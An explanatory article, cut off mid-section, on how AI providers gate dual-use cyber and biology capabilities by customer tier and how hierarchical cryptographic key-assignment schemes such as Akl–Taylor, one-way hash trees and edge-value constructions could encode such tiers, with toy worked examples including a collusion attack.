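# Hierarchical key derivation for tiered access to dual-use AI capabilities

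## What are capability tiers, and what is a key hierarchy?

A capability tier is a level of access to AI that permits some tasks, models or reduced safeguards that lower levels do not. Companies that run AI models now sort some of their customers into tiers, mostly for work in computer security and biology. A key hierarchy is a set of cryptographic keys in which the holder of a higher key can compute the lower keys, but not the reverse. Cryptographers have studied key hierarchies since the early 1980s as a way to control who can read encrypted documents. Both rank people and let those higher up do whatever those below them may do, so the key a caller holds might be used to determine which tier of a model the caller can reach. As far as public documents show, no AI company does this today.

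### Why providers offer tiers

A capability is dual-use when it can serve both protective and harmful ends. A model that can find a flaw in a web server's code can help the server's owner fix the flaw or help an intruder exploit it. Anthropic's announcement *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) cites this overlap to explain why the company's generally available Claude models block most cybersecurity work. The block also affects defenders, and Anthropic acknowledges that it still catches some ordinary secure coding. Protein design poses a similar problem, since the methods for designing a protein that neutralises a virus can overlap with those for designing a toxin.

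Giving everybody the same answer therefore does harm whether the provider grants access or refuses it. Granting it arms attackers, while the harm from refusing is easier to overlook. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a policy report on AI and cyber defence, explains that attackers who are refused can use open models just behind the best ones, steal an advanced model or, if they are states, build their own. If defenders get nothing, they fall behind opponents who already have similar tools. They fall further behind as freely available models improve, which strengthens the case for admitting some defenders.

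*Asymmetry by Design* proposes instead that access vary with risk. A developer would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to medium-risk ones through customer checks and fine-grained controls, and restrict the most dangerous to a few selected defenders. Access would also depend on how securely an organisation can handle the tool and how much others rely on that organisation. A software supplier whose product runs in thousands of hospitals has a stronger claim than a small shop. The report acknowledges that managing access to medium-risk capabilities is administratively and technically complex, and may need new technical measures.

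*BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests which biological requests a model refuses, recommends different tiers for biology. Developers would remove one category of content from the training data and refuse it to everyone except researchers checking that the removal worked. They would open a second category to verified scientists under institutional oversight, though restrictions on certain high-consequence pathogens and toxins would still apply to them. Ordinary biology would be open to everyone. *BioTIER* reported in July 2026 that nobody had yet deployed such verification systematically for AI biosecurity, although individual schemes exist. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes access for vetted developers and US government partners.

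Tiers thus shift some of the work from judging requests to judging people. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was making this shift, putting less emphasis on restricting what its models do and more on checking who gets the sensitive capabilities.

### Four steps from applicant to answer

The phrase "verified access" combines four separate steps. Suppose a firm of penetration testers, who attack computer systems with the owner's permission, applies for a cyber tier.

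The provider has to find out who the applicants are, which is usually called identity proofing. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards agency, defines this as collecting, validating and verifying information about a person to establish assurance in a claimed identity. For an AI tier, the provider will also want to know what the firm does and why it needs access, because confirming an identity doesn't show that the purpose is good. If the provider approves the application, it stores an entitlement record listing which tiers an organisation, project or user may use.

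Authentication comes later and recurs for as long as the firm uses the service. The firm's software calls the model through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another. Each request includes a credential, typically a long secret string called an API key. In NIST's *Digital Identity Model*, successful authentication shows that the sender possesses and controls a valid authenticator belonging to the account. An ordinary API key is a bearer credential, meaning it works for whoever holds it, so a thief who copies it from an employee's laptop can authenticate as easily as the firm can.

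Authorisation is the decision to grant access. According to NIST, a system typically makes this decision by evaluating attributes of the person or organisation asking. Here the provider's server looks up the customer's entitlement record, finds the cyber tier and allows the request. A customer who has passed the identity check and has a valid API key should still be refused if the record lists only the general tier.

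A provider can still limit how the model responds to a request that has passed the earlier steps. Providers run classifiers, separate programs that screen prompts and answers, and a tier may relax them without switching them off. *BioTIER* recommends a limit of this kind, withholding some pathogen content even from verified scientists. These limits can fail even when every earlier step works, since a classifier may block a legitimate test or a cleverly worded prompt may get past it.

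A key hierarchy can support authentication and authorisation. A key can show that the caller holds a credential the provider issued, and its position in the hierarchy can represent the caller's access tier. Checking the key does not establish whether a firm was honest in its application, or help a classifier tell dangerous answers from safe ones.

### The cryptographic vocabulary

A cryptographic key is a value that controls an operation such as encryption. When the same key both encrypts and decrypts, it is called symmetric, and the two parties using it must keep it secret. A simple example is a cipher that moves every letter forward by an agreed number of places. With the key 3, MEET AT NOON becomes PHHW DW QRRQ, and anyone who knows the key can move the letters back. This cipher is not secure in practice because an eavesdropper can try all 25 useful keys. A modern key of 128 random bits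 is one of about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities.

A one-way function is easy to compute and infeasible to invert. Ravinderpal Sandhu's *On Some Cryptographic Solutions for Access Control in a Tree Hierarchy* describes password storage as its oldest use in computing. The computer stores only the function's output for each password. When a user logs in, the computer applies the function to what the user types and compares the result with the stored output. An intruder who steals the stored list has no practical way to invert the function, but can still run it on likely guesses. A one-way function therefore protects a long random key much better than an easily guessed password.

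A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag that the sender computes from a message and a symmetric key. NIST's *Glossary* for its guidelines on passing login information between systems describes it as a checksum that detects both accidental and intentional changes. For example, a customer might send the request "scan this file" with a tag. The provider, which holds the same key, recomputes the tag and compares the two. If someone has changed the request to "scan that file" in transit, the tags will not match, and that person cannot make a valid new tag without the key. The customer never sends the key itself, unlike an ordinary API key, which the caller sends with every request. Because both parties hold the key, a tag cannot prove to an outsider which of them made it. A MAC alone also does not prevent replay attacks, in which an eavesdropper records a request with its valid tag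 and sends both again. To prevent these, each message must contain something that the provider will accept only once.

In mathematics, a partial order is a ranking in which some pairs may have neither member above the other. Here, x ≤ y means that tier y permits everything tier x permits. *Cryptographic Enforcement of Information Flow Policies without Public Information via Tree Partitions* (Crampton, Farley and colleagues, 2016) gives the three standard conditions on such a relation. Every tier is ≤ itself. If x ≤ y and y ≤ x, then x and y are the same tier. If x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z.

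A system might have a general tier, a cyber tier and a biology tier. The general tier is below the other two. Cyber and biology are incomparable, because a malware analyst isn't entitled to restricted virology, nor is a virologist entitled to tools for writing exploits. If every pair of tiers is comparable, the order is a chain.

### Keys that compute other keys

Consider an office that grades its documents top secret, secret or unclassified, and restricts even the unclassified ones to staff. Employees may read documents graded at or below their clearance. The office can enforce this by encrypting each grade under its own key and giving employees the keys for every grade they may read. But someone cleared for top secret then carries three keys, and in an organisation with a hundred grades and departments, the people at the top might carry a hundred. Akl and Taylor (1983), in *Cryptographic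 Solution to a Multilevel Security Problem*, proposed giving each employee only one key, which reduces storage but requires a little computation when someone opens a lower-grade document. The holder of the top-secret key can compute the secret key, and from that the unclassified key, but computing a higher key from a lower one is infeasible.

Akl and Taylor's was the first key assignment scheme, a method of giving each security class a key from which the keys of all lower classes, and no others, can be computed. A security class is a level in the hierarchy, such as the top-secret grade, and here each capability tier is one class. Their scheme worked for any partial order, not just a chain like the three grades, and it prevented collusion, in which key holders pool their keys to compute one that none of them was given. According to Blanton's *Key management in hierarchical access control systems*,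 designers of such schemes try to limit the number of keys a user must hold, the computation the user must do, and the resources the server must maintain.

The scheme's two inventors designed it for a central authority that sends data to users in many classes, a setting they described with two co-authors in *An Optimal Algorithm for Assigning Cryptographic Keys to Control Access* (MacKinnon, Taylor and colleagues, 1985). The authority encrypts each item once, under the key of the class it is meant for, and stores or broadcasts that single copy. Anyone may have the encrypted copy, but only those who hold or can compute the right key can read it.

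Later uses work the same way. Crampton (2006), in *Lazy Updates in Key Assignment Schemes for Hierarchical Access Control*, traces the underlying access rule to military systems and lists pay television, secure databases and secure mail among its other applications. A satellite broadcast reaches every household with a dish, but only those with the decryption key can watch it. Cloud storage is a more recent case. Castiglione, De Santis and colleagues, in *Supporting dynamic updates in storage clouds with the Akl–Taylor scheme*, assume a storage company that may try to read its customers' files, or work with malicious users to do so. The owners encrypt the files before uploading them, and the company never sees the keys. In all these cases, someone who holds the key can read the data without making a request for anyone to examine.

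### A guarded service and an encrypted file

Most computer systems control access not with encryption but with a reference monitor, a trusted component that checks each user's request against the policy before allowing access to the resource. Garrison, Shull and colleagues (2016), in *On the Practicality of Cryptographically Enforcing Dynamic Access Control Policies*, observe that most work on access control relies on such a monitor, and that this becomes a problem when the resource is on infrastructure its owner does not trust. Crampton and colleagues similarly write that a checking component is entirely appropriate when the organisation that defined the policy also enforces it. Encryption is useful when that is not the case, as with third-party storage or with films and music that play on the customer's own device.

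An AI company that serves its model through an API falls on the first side of that line. It writes the tier policy, owns the entitlement records and runs the model on computers it controls. Liu, Michalas and Warinschi (2022), in *Cryptographic Role-Based Access Control, Reconsidered*, raise the usual objection to reference monitors, that a monitor is a single point of failure and must be permanently online to handle every request. The need to be online matters less here because a model behind an API must be online to answer anyway, but a fault in the monitor could still open every tier at once.

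Encryption controls who can read a file, but even the cloud storage system that Garrison and colleagues designed keeps a small monitor on the server to decide who may change one. A call to an AI model is more like changing a file than reading it, because the caller has no locked copy of the model to open and is asking the provider's machines to do some work. The provider's software determines whether they do it. That software has to evaluate a derived key sent with the request as evidence, since the key opens nothing by itself.

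Nothing checks who is opening an encrypted file, so access depends entirely on who has the keys. An API provider, however, can check every request and look up the caller's tier in its own records, so derived keys are worth having at an API only if they add something to that lookup.

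## How do AI companies enforce tiers today?

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish setup instructions for their cybersecurity tiers, detailed enough to show how that lookup works in practice. They revise these instructions often. Unless another date is given, Anthropic's rules here date from 2 December 2026 and OpenAI's from 21 November.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Until October 2026, Anthropic offered less restricted cyber capabilities in two ways. Project Glasswing, launched in April, gave a small group of organisations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos, the company's strongest model line. The original Cyber Verification Program reduced the safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models for vetted defenders, with a single level of access. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that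 Mythos would join the program, and on 6 October Anthropic relaunched the program with three tiers. Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes the tiers as follows.

| Tier | Main work permitted | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, and sorting and confirming reported vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations; individual access covers one person |
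| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, imitating real attackers, and writing exploits and other offensive tools | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Anthropic's Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to use Defense Access.

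All three tiers include the same models, currently Mythos 5.2 and 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. At higher tiers, the safeguards allow more cyber work. Some activity is prohibited at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working) and the mass destruction of data. No tier relaxes Anthropic's biology safeguards, and *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs life scientists to a separate verification programme.

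Applicants need more evidence for the higher tiers. For Defense Access, they verify their identity, describe their security work and attest to certain security controls. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A penetration-testing firm applying for Red Team Access also needs proof of its standing, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks but warns that high demand is causing delays. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application with the US government, and applicants must explain what Red Team Access does not let them do.

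Some of the criteria concern the applicant's circumstances more than its skill. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the legal environment an organisation operates in and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. It also says Anthropic will be more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

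### From approval to a working tier

When Anthropic approves an application, it issues a grant to the organisation. On most products the grant has no effect until an administrator assigns it to particular people. For API customers, the administrator does this in the Claude Console, the website where they manage their accounts. The Console divides an organisation's account into workspaces, and a grant applies only to the workspaces the administrator chooses.

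According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, a programme applies only to API traffic from workspaces that meet its requirements. An administrator creates a workspace, because the default one is not eligible, and adds only the people who should have the advanced capabilities. The administrator then opens the programme's page and turns on access for that workspace. The Console keeps the workspace inactive until it meets all the requirements.

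Claude Enterprise, the product for large organisations' staff, uses roles instead of workspaces. An owner creates a custom role, assigns groups of employees to it and attaches the grant. The cheaper Team plan doesn't divide users this way, so Defense Access on that plan covers every user.

The user limits apply to the whole organisation, and every organisation administrator takes a seat. A firm with 70 testers and six separate administrators would therefore need 76 seats, one over the Red Team limit. Anthropic would then suspend the tier in all the firm's workspaces until the number fell to 75. For the two higher tiers, the administrator may add only members of the team named in the application.

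A company can hold more than one tier. Anthropic advises keeping each grant in its own workspace, role or cloud account, and giving Specialized Access only to the few people whose work is still blocked under Red Team Access. Most of the security team would have Defense Access, and employees who do no security work would have no grant.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's cyber access programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red, which *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced on 10 August. Customers without either have standard access. Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and checking that a patch works, while Red adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development. Individuals and organisations can apply for Blue. Only organisations can apply for Red, although OpenAI says some individuals have it as an exception.

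Unlike Anthropic's programme, Daybreak can give higher tiers access to different models as well as relax safeguards. A refusal at OpenAI can come from system-level safeguards that screen requests or from the model's own training. Blue relaxes the screening on some general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Sol. Red relaxes it on more of them and also gives access to models OpenAI has trained specifically for cybersecurity, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber. One of these, GPT-6 Cyber, needs further approval.

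OpenAI's launch announcement includes a test that separates the effect of relaxing the screening from the effect of opening a different model. The company gave its models requests for advanced offensive work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together, and counted how often they complied. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with standard access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0% with Red. For these requests, nearly all the gain came from the different model. The test covers only the hardest offensive requests, so it provides little evidence of how much Blue helps with the defensive tasks it is meant for.

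Persona, an identity verification company, runs a business check on an organisation seeking access, and OpenAI then does its own review. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that OpenAI then decides whether the organisation is eligible for Blue, Red or both.

As at Anthropic, approval alone does not give a customer access. OpenAI divides an API customer's account into projects, each with its own API keys, and Daybreak is off by default in all of them. An owner of the whole organisation has to turn on the approved tier in a project's settings. A project owner cannot do this, and the default project is not eligible. For employees who sign in through ChatGPT, an administrator sets access separately by role.

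According to OpenAI, an owner sees the Blue switch if their organisation is eligible for either tier, but sees the Red switch only if it is eligible for Red. An organisation eligible for Red can therefore also use Blue, but not the reverse. OpenAI enforces this ordering by deciding which settings each organisation may turn on, whereas a key assignment scheme would enforce it mathematically.

### The access_programs.cyber field

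OpenAI's customers can also choose a tier for each request. The *WebSocket events* reference page defines an optional field, `access_programs.cyber`, that accepts three values: `standard`, `daybreak_blue` and `daybreak_red`. A firm with Red approval can use the field to run routine work under standard safeguards and reserve the relaxed ones for jobs that need them.

If the request leaves the field out, the API works out a tier from the model and from what the organisation and project may use. Some models have a cyber tier of their own. By default:

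- A model with no cyber tier runs with standard access.
- A Blue-tier model runs with Blue if the customer is authorised. Otherwise it falls back to standard access, unless the model requires Daybreak.
- A Red-tier model runs with Red, and the customer must be authorised to use it.

If a customer without Daybreak access sends a request that requires it, the API returns error 403, the standard web code for a refused request.

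Individual models can depart from these defaults. GPT-6.1 Terra uses the more restrictive standard safeguards unless the request names a Daybreak tier. OpenAI says this rule applies from that model onwards. With earlier models, a request that didn't name a tier could get the highest one available to the customer.

The field contains no secret, and anyone can write daybreak_red in it. It selects among the tiers a customer already has, and does not grant access to a model or switch the request to a different one. The selection is separate from the customer's rank, so even an organisation with Red approval must set the field to daybreak_blue to get reduced refusals from GPT-6 Sol.

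On Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, OpenAI instead gives Blue and Red separate model names, and customers choose the tier by choosing the name. They still need OpenAI's approval to use either.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose the penetration-testing firm has Red approval and wants GPT-5.6 Cyber to show that a flaw in one of the firm's own test servers can be exploited. The firm's software sends the prompt with an API key, the model's name and the value daybreak_red. OpenAI lists the conditions such a request must meet, but not the order in which its servers check them.

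The API key identifies one organisation and one project. The project must have Red switched on, and the organisation must be eligible for Red. Every Red organisation may use GPT-5.6 Cyber, so eligibility for Red is enough in this case. The project's setting and the organisation's eligibility together make up the firm's entitlement record. If both allow the request, OpenAI runs the chosen model with reduced refusals.

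An approved customer may still not get an answer. OpenAI warns that its remaining safeguards can block or slow a request, or send it to a fallback model. The model itself may also decline the request.

If the same firm requests the same model with a key from another project where Red is off, the API should return error 403. It should also return 403 if a firm with only Blue approval writes daybreak_red in the field. A firm with only Blue approval can use GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model, if its account includes it, but standard safeguards apply because only Red relaxes them for that model.

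Anthropic's process is similar, except that its setup steps include no field for naming a tier. The firm's credential identifies a workspace, which must have an active grant and meet the tier's requirements. A firm with two tiers therefore chooses between them by sending the request from the appropriate workspace. According to Anthropic, a request made outside the right workspace can return error 404 ("not found") for the model, as if the model did not exist. An expired login or token produces error 401, which means authentication failed.

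### Which credentials each tier accepts

Anthropic is phasing out ordinary API keys, which are bearer credentials, from its cyber programme. Until 15 December 2026, Defense Access accepts API keys only if they expire within seven days. Organisations must also use multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

From 15 December, Defense Access will require multi-factor authentication that resists phishing, in which a fake login page tricks someone into giving away their details. Defense Access will also stop accepting API keys, but Anthropic's instructions differ on which ones. The application instructions rule out "static or long-lived API keys", while the setup steps rule out all API keys.

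The instructions for the two higher tiers contain a larger discrepancy. The application section requires Red Team and Specialized applicants to attest to controls that include replacing API keys at least every seven days, but the Console setup steps on the same page say both tiers must have API keys turned off. The seven-day rule may cover keys the organisation uses elsewhere, but Anthropic does not explain the difference. A firm that turns off all its API keys would satisfy both instructions.

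The other controls also get stricter at higher tiers. Red Team applicants need phishing-resistant authentication, accounts on their organisation's email domain, devices the organisation controls, background checks and restrictions on outgoing network traffic. Specialized applicants need all of these plus single sign-on, which lets staff reach many services through one login, and managed devices with malware protection. Anthropic asks applicants to attest to these controls, and the Console checks some requirements itself before activating a workspace.

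Anthropic recommends replacing API keys with Workload Identity Federation, which lets a customer's software prove its identity without storing a permanent secret. The customer's existing identity provider, the system that manages accounts for its staff and software, gives the customer's program a signed statement identifying it. The program sends the statement to Anthropic, which checks it against trust rules the customer has set up in the Console. If the statement passes, Anthropic returns an access token for the program to use in its API calls.

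These tokens expire within minutes, according to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*. It cautions that the method is only as strong as the identity provider, since an attacker who controlled the provider could have it sign false statements. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) announced the method's general availability on 17 June, along with an interactive login that lets developers, too, work without a permanent API key.

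OpenAI's most specific credential rule applies to individuals, who need a physical security key to use Blue. This is a small device that stores a cryptographic key and uses it to prove the owner's identity at sign-in. The device must meet the FIDO2 standard and prevent the key from being copied out. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify, because the software may be able to copy it to other devices. When the user registers the device, OpenAI checks its model using signed information from the device.

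OpenAI announced in August that this rule would start on 1 September, but the help page now gives existing users until 1 October. Users must also turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and emailed or texted codes. Users who later turn this setting off, or no longer have a qualifying device on the account, can lose Blue approval.

OpenAI has different rules for organisations. It requires single sign-on wherever an organisation uses Red, and by default it accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses the customer has registered. This makes a stolen API key less useful, because the thief would also have to send requests through the customer's network. The API still takes an ordinary key from the enabled project. A physical security key protects account sign-in but does not sign each request that a program sends later.

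### Where the tier is stored

Both companies can change a customer's tier without changing the customer's credential. OpenAI's instructions tell customers who turn on Red for a project to use a key from that project, and mention a new key only for customers who have moved to another project or organisation. The change takes effect in OpenAI's records within about 15 minutes. When an Anthropic customer exceeds its user limit, its workspaces lose the tier but their credentials stay the same.

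Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documents a way to derive one tier's credential from another's. A Red customer at OpenAI who wants Blue for a particular request keeps the same API key and changes the field. An Anthropic customer with both Red Team and Defense Access uses a separate credential for each workspace and cannot compute one from the other. Public instructions might not reveal how the companies generate keys internally, but in the systems they describe, the provider stores the tier as a setting for an organisation and its workspaces, projects or roles, and uses the credential to find the right settings.

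## How can a key produce lower keys but not higher ones?

Suppose a provider has three tiers, with red above blue and blue above standard, and wants to build that order into the keys. The tier names resemble OpenAI's, but the keys are hypothetical.

Computing lower keys from higher ones saves deliveries as well as storage. Sandhu points out that if the keys are unrelated, an organisation that adds a class near the bottom has to deliver the new key to everyone above it. The organisation doesn't need to send them the new key if they can compute it from one they already hold.

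### Hashing down a tree

For a chain, a single public one-way function is enough. The provider picks the red key at random, applies the function to get the blue key, and applies it again to get the standard key. A blue customer can compute the standard key but not the red one. The method fails when a class has two others directly beneath it, because the function would give both the same key.

Sandhu's remedy is to mix each class's name into the calculation. In a tree, every class except the top one has a single parent directly above it, and Sandhu computes a child's key by encrypting the child's name under the parent's key. The 1987 paper suggests DES, the standard cipher of the time. A present-day version would more likely use HMAC, a common way to make a MAC from a hash function, which turns any input into a short string of fixed length:

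`child key = HMAC(parent key, child name)`

In the example, the blue key is HMAC(red key, "blue") and the standard key is HMAC(blue key, "standard"). A red customer stores only the red key and runs HMAC twice to get the standard key. A blue customer knows the word "blue" and the blue key, but to get the red key they would have to find the key for which HMAC produces the blue key from that word. With the widely used hash function SHA-256, the keys can be 256 bits long, so there are about 10^77 possible keys to try.

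A one-way function stops customers from computing higher keys, but not necessarily from computing the keys of sibling tiers. Suppose the red tier has a second child called green, and the provider computes each child's key as g(parent key) XOR child name, where g is one-way. XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ, so XORing with the same string twice has no effect. A blue customer still can't find the red key, since that would mean inverting g. But the customer can get the green key by XORing the blue key with "blue" and then with "green".

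The function therefore has to be pseudorandom, which is a stronger requirement. Someone who doesn't know the key must be unable to tell the function's outputs from random strings, even after choosing the inputs. The blue key then reveals nothing useful about the green key. Sandhu thought it safe to assume that a strong cipher would prevent such sideways attacks, but did not prove it. Zheng, Hardjono and Seberry, in *New Solutions to the Problem of Access Control in a Hierarchy*, note that any one-way function can be used to build a pseudorandom one, though this takes more work than the XOR formula above.

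The tree requires little storage or computation. Each customer stores one key, and the only public information is the function and the names of the classes. Computing a lower key takes one HMAC per level. Sandhu estimated that in a tree with 11 levels, someone at the top needs up to ten DES encryptions to derive a key at the bottom. That is as much work as encrypting another 80 bytes of data, which doubles the work for an 80-byte message but adds little for a large file. A customer can also store recently computed keys to avoid deriving them again.

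*Safecloud* (2026), a design for encrypted cloud storage, uses the same idea for streaming. It derives every key from one 32-byte root using HKDF, a key derivation function built on HMAC, and gives each key its own label. The root produces keys for ranges of a file, and each range key produces keys for the chunks in that range. Someone with a range key can therefore decrypt those chunks but cannot compute the root.

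The tree's main limitation is that each key comes from exactly one parent, so the tree does not directly suit a tier that sits beneath two others.

### Raising a secret number to public powers

Akl and Taylor's scheme replaces hashing with arithmetic on remainders. The expression "a mod n" means the remainder when n divides a, so 1,000 mod 253 is 241. The provider chooses two large primes, p and q, and keeps them secret, but publishes their product n. It also chooses a secret starting number K0 and gives each class i a public exponent t_i. The key for that class is:

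`K_i = K0^t_i mod n`

When t_i divides t_j, a customer in class i can compute the key for class j by raising their own key to the power t_j / t_i. This works because the class i key is K0 raised to the power t_i, so raising it to the power t_j / t_i gives K0 raised to the power t_j, which is the class j key.

A toy version for the three tiers uses p = 11 and q = 23, so n = 253, with K0 = 10.

| Tier | Public exponent | Calculation | Key |
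|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 10^1 mod 253 | 10 |
| Blue | 3 | 10^3 mod 253 | 241 |
| Standard | 21 | 10^21 mod 253 | 76 |

A blue customer who wants the standard key divides 21 by 3 to get 7, then computes 241^7 mod 253, which is 76. A red customer computes 10^21 mod 253 and gets the same answer without finding the blue key first.

The exponents don't divide evenly in the other direction. To get from 241 to the red key, a blue customer has to find a number whose cube leaves the remainder 241. Finding an ordinary cube root is easy because larger numbers have larger cubes, so a few guesses show whether to go higher or lower. Remainders don't keep that order. The cubes of 10, 11 and 12 leave 241, 66 and 210, so a wrong guess doesn't show where to look next.

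Someone who knows the two primes can undo the cubing quickly. Multiplying 11 − 1 by 23 − 1 gives 220. The next step is to find a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 220. The number 147 works, because 3 × 147 = 441 = 2 × 220 + 1. Raising 241 to the power 147 then recovers the original number, since 241^147 mod 253 is 10. The provider can do this because it chose the primes, and anyone else can do it here because 253 is easy to factor. Sandhu's paper called for primes of about a hundred decimal digits each. Current systems commonly use an n of at least 2,048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits.

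The difficulty of extracting roots modulo n is also the basis of RSA, the public-key encryption system published in 1978. Anyone who can factor n can extract the roots, but there may be a way to extract them without factoring. *Provably Secure Key Assignment Schemes from Factoring* (Freire and Paterson, 2011) gives a different construction for chains, whose resistance to key recovery depends only on factoring being hard. A large enough quantum computer could factor n and break both designs, but no comparable quantum attack on HMAC is known.

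### Choosing the exponents

Each exponent t_i must divide t_j exactly when class i may access class j. Akl and Taylor give each class its own prime, separate from the secret p and q. A class's exponent is the product of the primes of all the classes it may *not* access.

In the toy chain, the red tier has the prime 3 and the blue tier has 7. Red may access everything, so its exponent is 1. Blue may not access red, so its exponent is 3. Standard may access neither red nor blue, so its exponent is 3 × 7 = 21.

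The exponents grow quickly because each new class adds a prime that many other classes have to include. MacKinnon and colleagues estimate that the product of the primes has 212 decimal digits for 100 classes and 499 for 200 classes. They make the exponents smaller by splitting the hierarchy into chains and using powers of a single prime within each chain, so the toy exponents would become 1, 3 and 9. In a five-class example from Castiglione and colleagues, the largest exponent falls from 1,155 to 225.

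The reduction is smaller for wide hierarchies, which need many chains. For 127 classes in seven layers, each twice the size of the one above, MacKinnon and colleagues' method shortens the largest number from about 285 digits to 210. Sandhu adds that the method helps little in a broad, shallow tree, because almost every class at the bottom needs its own chain.

### How two customers can pool their keys

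Even exponents that match the hierarchy can be unsafe. MacKinnon and colleagues give an example in which two incomparable classes have the exponents 4 and 9. Neither number divides the other, so neither customer alone can compute the other's key. But if they collude, they can recover K0 and from it every key in the system.

With the toy values, suppose a cyber customer holds 10^4 mod 253, which is 133, and a biology customer holds 10^9 mod 253, which is 43. They can recover K0 as follows:

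1. They square the cyber key, which turns 10^4 into 10^8. The result is 133^2 mod 253 = 232.
2. They find the number that gives 1 when multiplied by 232 modulo 253. Euclid's algorithm finds it quickly, and here it is 12, since 232 × 12 = 2,784 = 11 × 253 + 1. Multiplying by 12 therefore has the same effect as dividing by 10^8.
3. They multiply the biology key by 12. This gives 516, and 516 mod 253 is 10, which is K0.

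The attack works because 9 − 2·4 = 1. The two customers can multiply, divide and take powers, so they can reach any exponent of the form 4x + 9y, where x and y are integers. They never have to extract a root or factor n, so real systems with much larger values of n are just as vulnerable.

In general, the exponents that a group can reach this way are the multiples of the greatest common divisor (gcd) of the exponents they hold. For 4 and 9 the gcd is 1, so the pair can reach every exponent. For 6 and 9 it is 3, so the pair could not reach K0 itself. Akl and Taylor showed that a group can feasibly compute a key if and only if the gcd of its members' exponents divides the exponent of that key. Their argument assumes that extracting roots modulo n is infeasible.

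MacKinnon and colleagues turn this into a condition that a provider can check before issuing any keys. For each class i, the gcd of the exponents of all classes not entitled to i's key must not divide t_i. The condition then also holds for any smaller group of these classes, because the smaller group's gcd is a multiple of the full group's gcd and so cannot divide t_i either.

Akl and Taylor's prime products always meet this condition. Every class that may not access class i has i's prime as a factor of its exponent, so the prime is a factor of the gcd. The prime is not a factor of i's exponent, so the gcd cannot divide that exponent. Suppose a master class has the prime 3, with cyber (7) and biology (13) below it. Cyber's exponent is 3 × 13 = 39 and biology's is 3 × 7 = 21. If a cyber customer and a biology customer pool their keys, the lowest power of K0 they can compute is the cube, but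 the master key is K0.

Collusion has also defeated later schemes. *Controlling access in large partially ordered hierarchies using cryptographic keys* (Hwang and Yang, 2003) lists two designs from 1992 and 1993 that other researchers found insecure against cooperating users. A designer who checks only that each user alone gets the right keys can easily miss what several users can do together.

### Joining random keys with public values

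In the tree and in Akl and Taylor's scheme, a higher key determines the lower ones. Atallah, Blanton and colleagues (2006), in *Dynamic and Efficient Key Management for Access Hierarchies*, start instead with an independent random key for every class. They then publish a value for each link, or edge, between a class and one directly below it. The value lets a holder of the higher key recover the lower one:

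`edge value = lower key XOR F(higher key, lower label)`

F is a pseudorandom function such as HMAC, and the label is a public string identifying the lower class. To go down a level, a customer computes F from the higher key and the lower label, then XORs the result with the edge value. The two copies of F's output cancel, leaving the lower key.

This example uses four-bit keys, which are far too short for real use. Suppose the blue key is 1100 and F(red key, blue label) is 0110. The provider publishes 1100 XOR 0110, which is 1010. A red customer computes 0110 and XORs it with 1010 to get 1100, the blue key. Someone without either key sees only 1010, which could come from any four-bit blue key, depending on F's output.

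A blue customer can XOR the blue key with the edge value to get 0110, the output of F, but would still have to find the red key that produced it. Customers who pool their keys gain no algebraic shortcut like the one in Akl and Taylor's scheme, because the provider chose the keys independently.

Each customer again stores one key. The provider publishes one label per class and one value per edge, and going down a level takes one evaluation of F and one XOR. A class can have several edges leading into it, so the method works for hierarchies that are not trees.

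| Construction | Customer stores | Public information | Work to go down d levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way tree | One key | Class names | d HMACs |
| Powers modulo n | One number smaller than n | n and one exponent per class | One exponentiation, often with a large exponent |
| Random keys with edge values | One key | One label per class and one value per edge | d evaluations of F and d XORs |

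All of these requirements are trivial for three tiers, but the differences between them grow with the hierarchy. Sandhu puts the public exponents for 1,000 classes in Akl and Taylor's scheme at about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. A tree of 1,000 classes has 999 edges, so the method of Atallah and colleagues would need about 64 kilobytes with 256-bit labels and edge values.

Deriving a key takes longer in a deep hierarchy, and Atallah and colleagues, who give power grids and aircraft designs as examples, shorten the path by adding edges that skip levels. For any tree, they can reduce the work to three operations, but this requires somewhat more public information. A provider with three tiers has little need for the extra edges because it never has to go down more than two levels.

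### What counts as a secure scheme

Atallah and colleagues set aside many earlier schemes because other researchers had found them insecure or incorrect. To avoid the same problem, they define security as a game between a challenger, who runs the scheme, and an attacker. The game has two versions, one stricter than the other.

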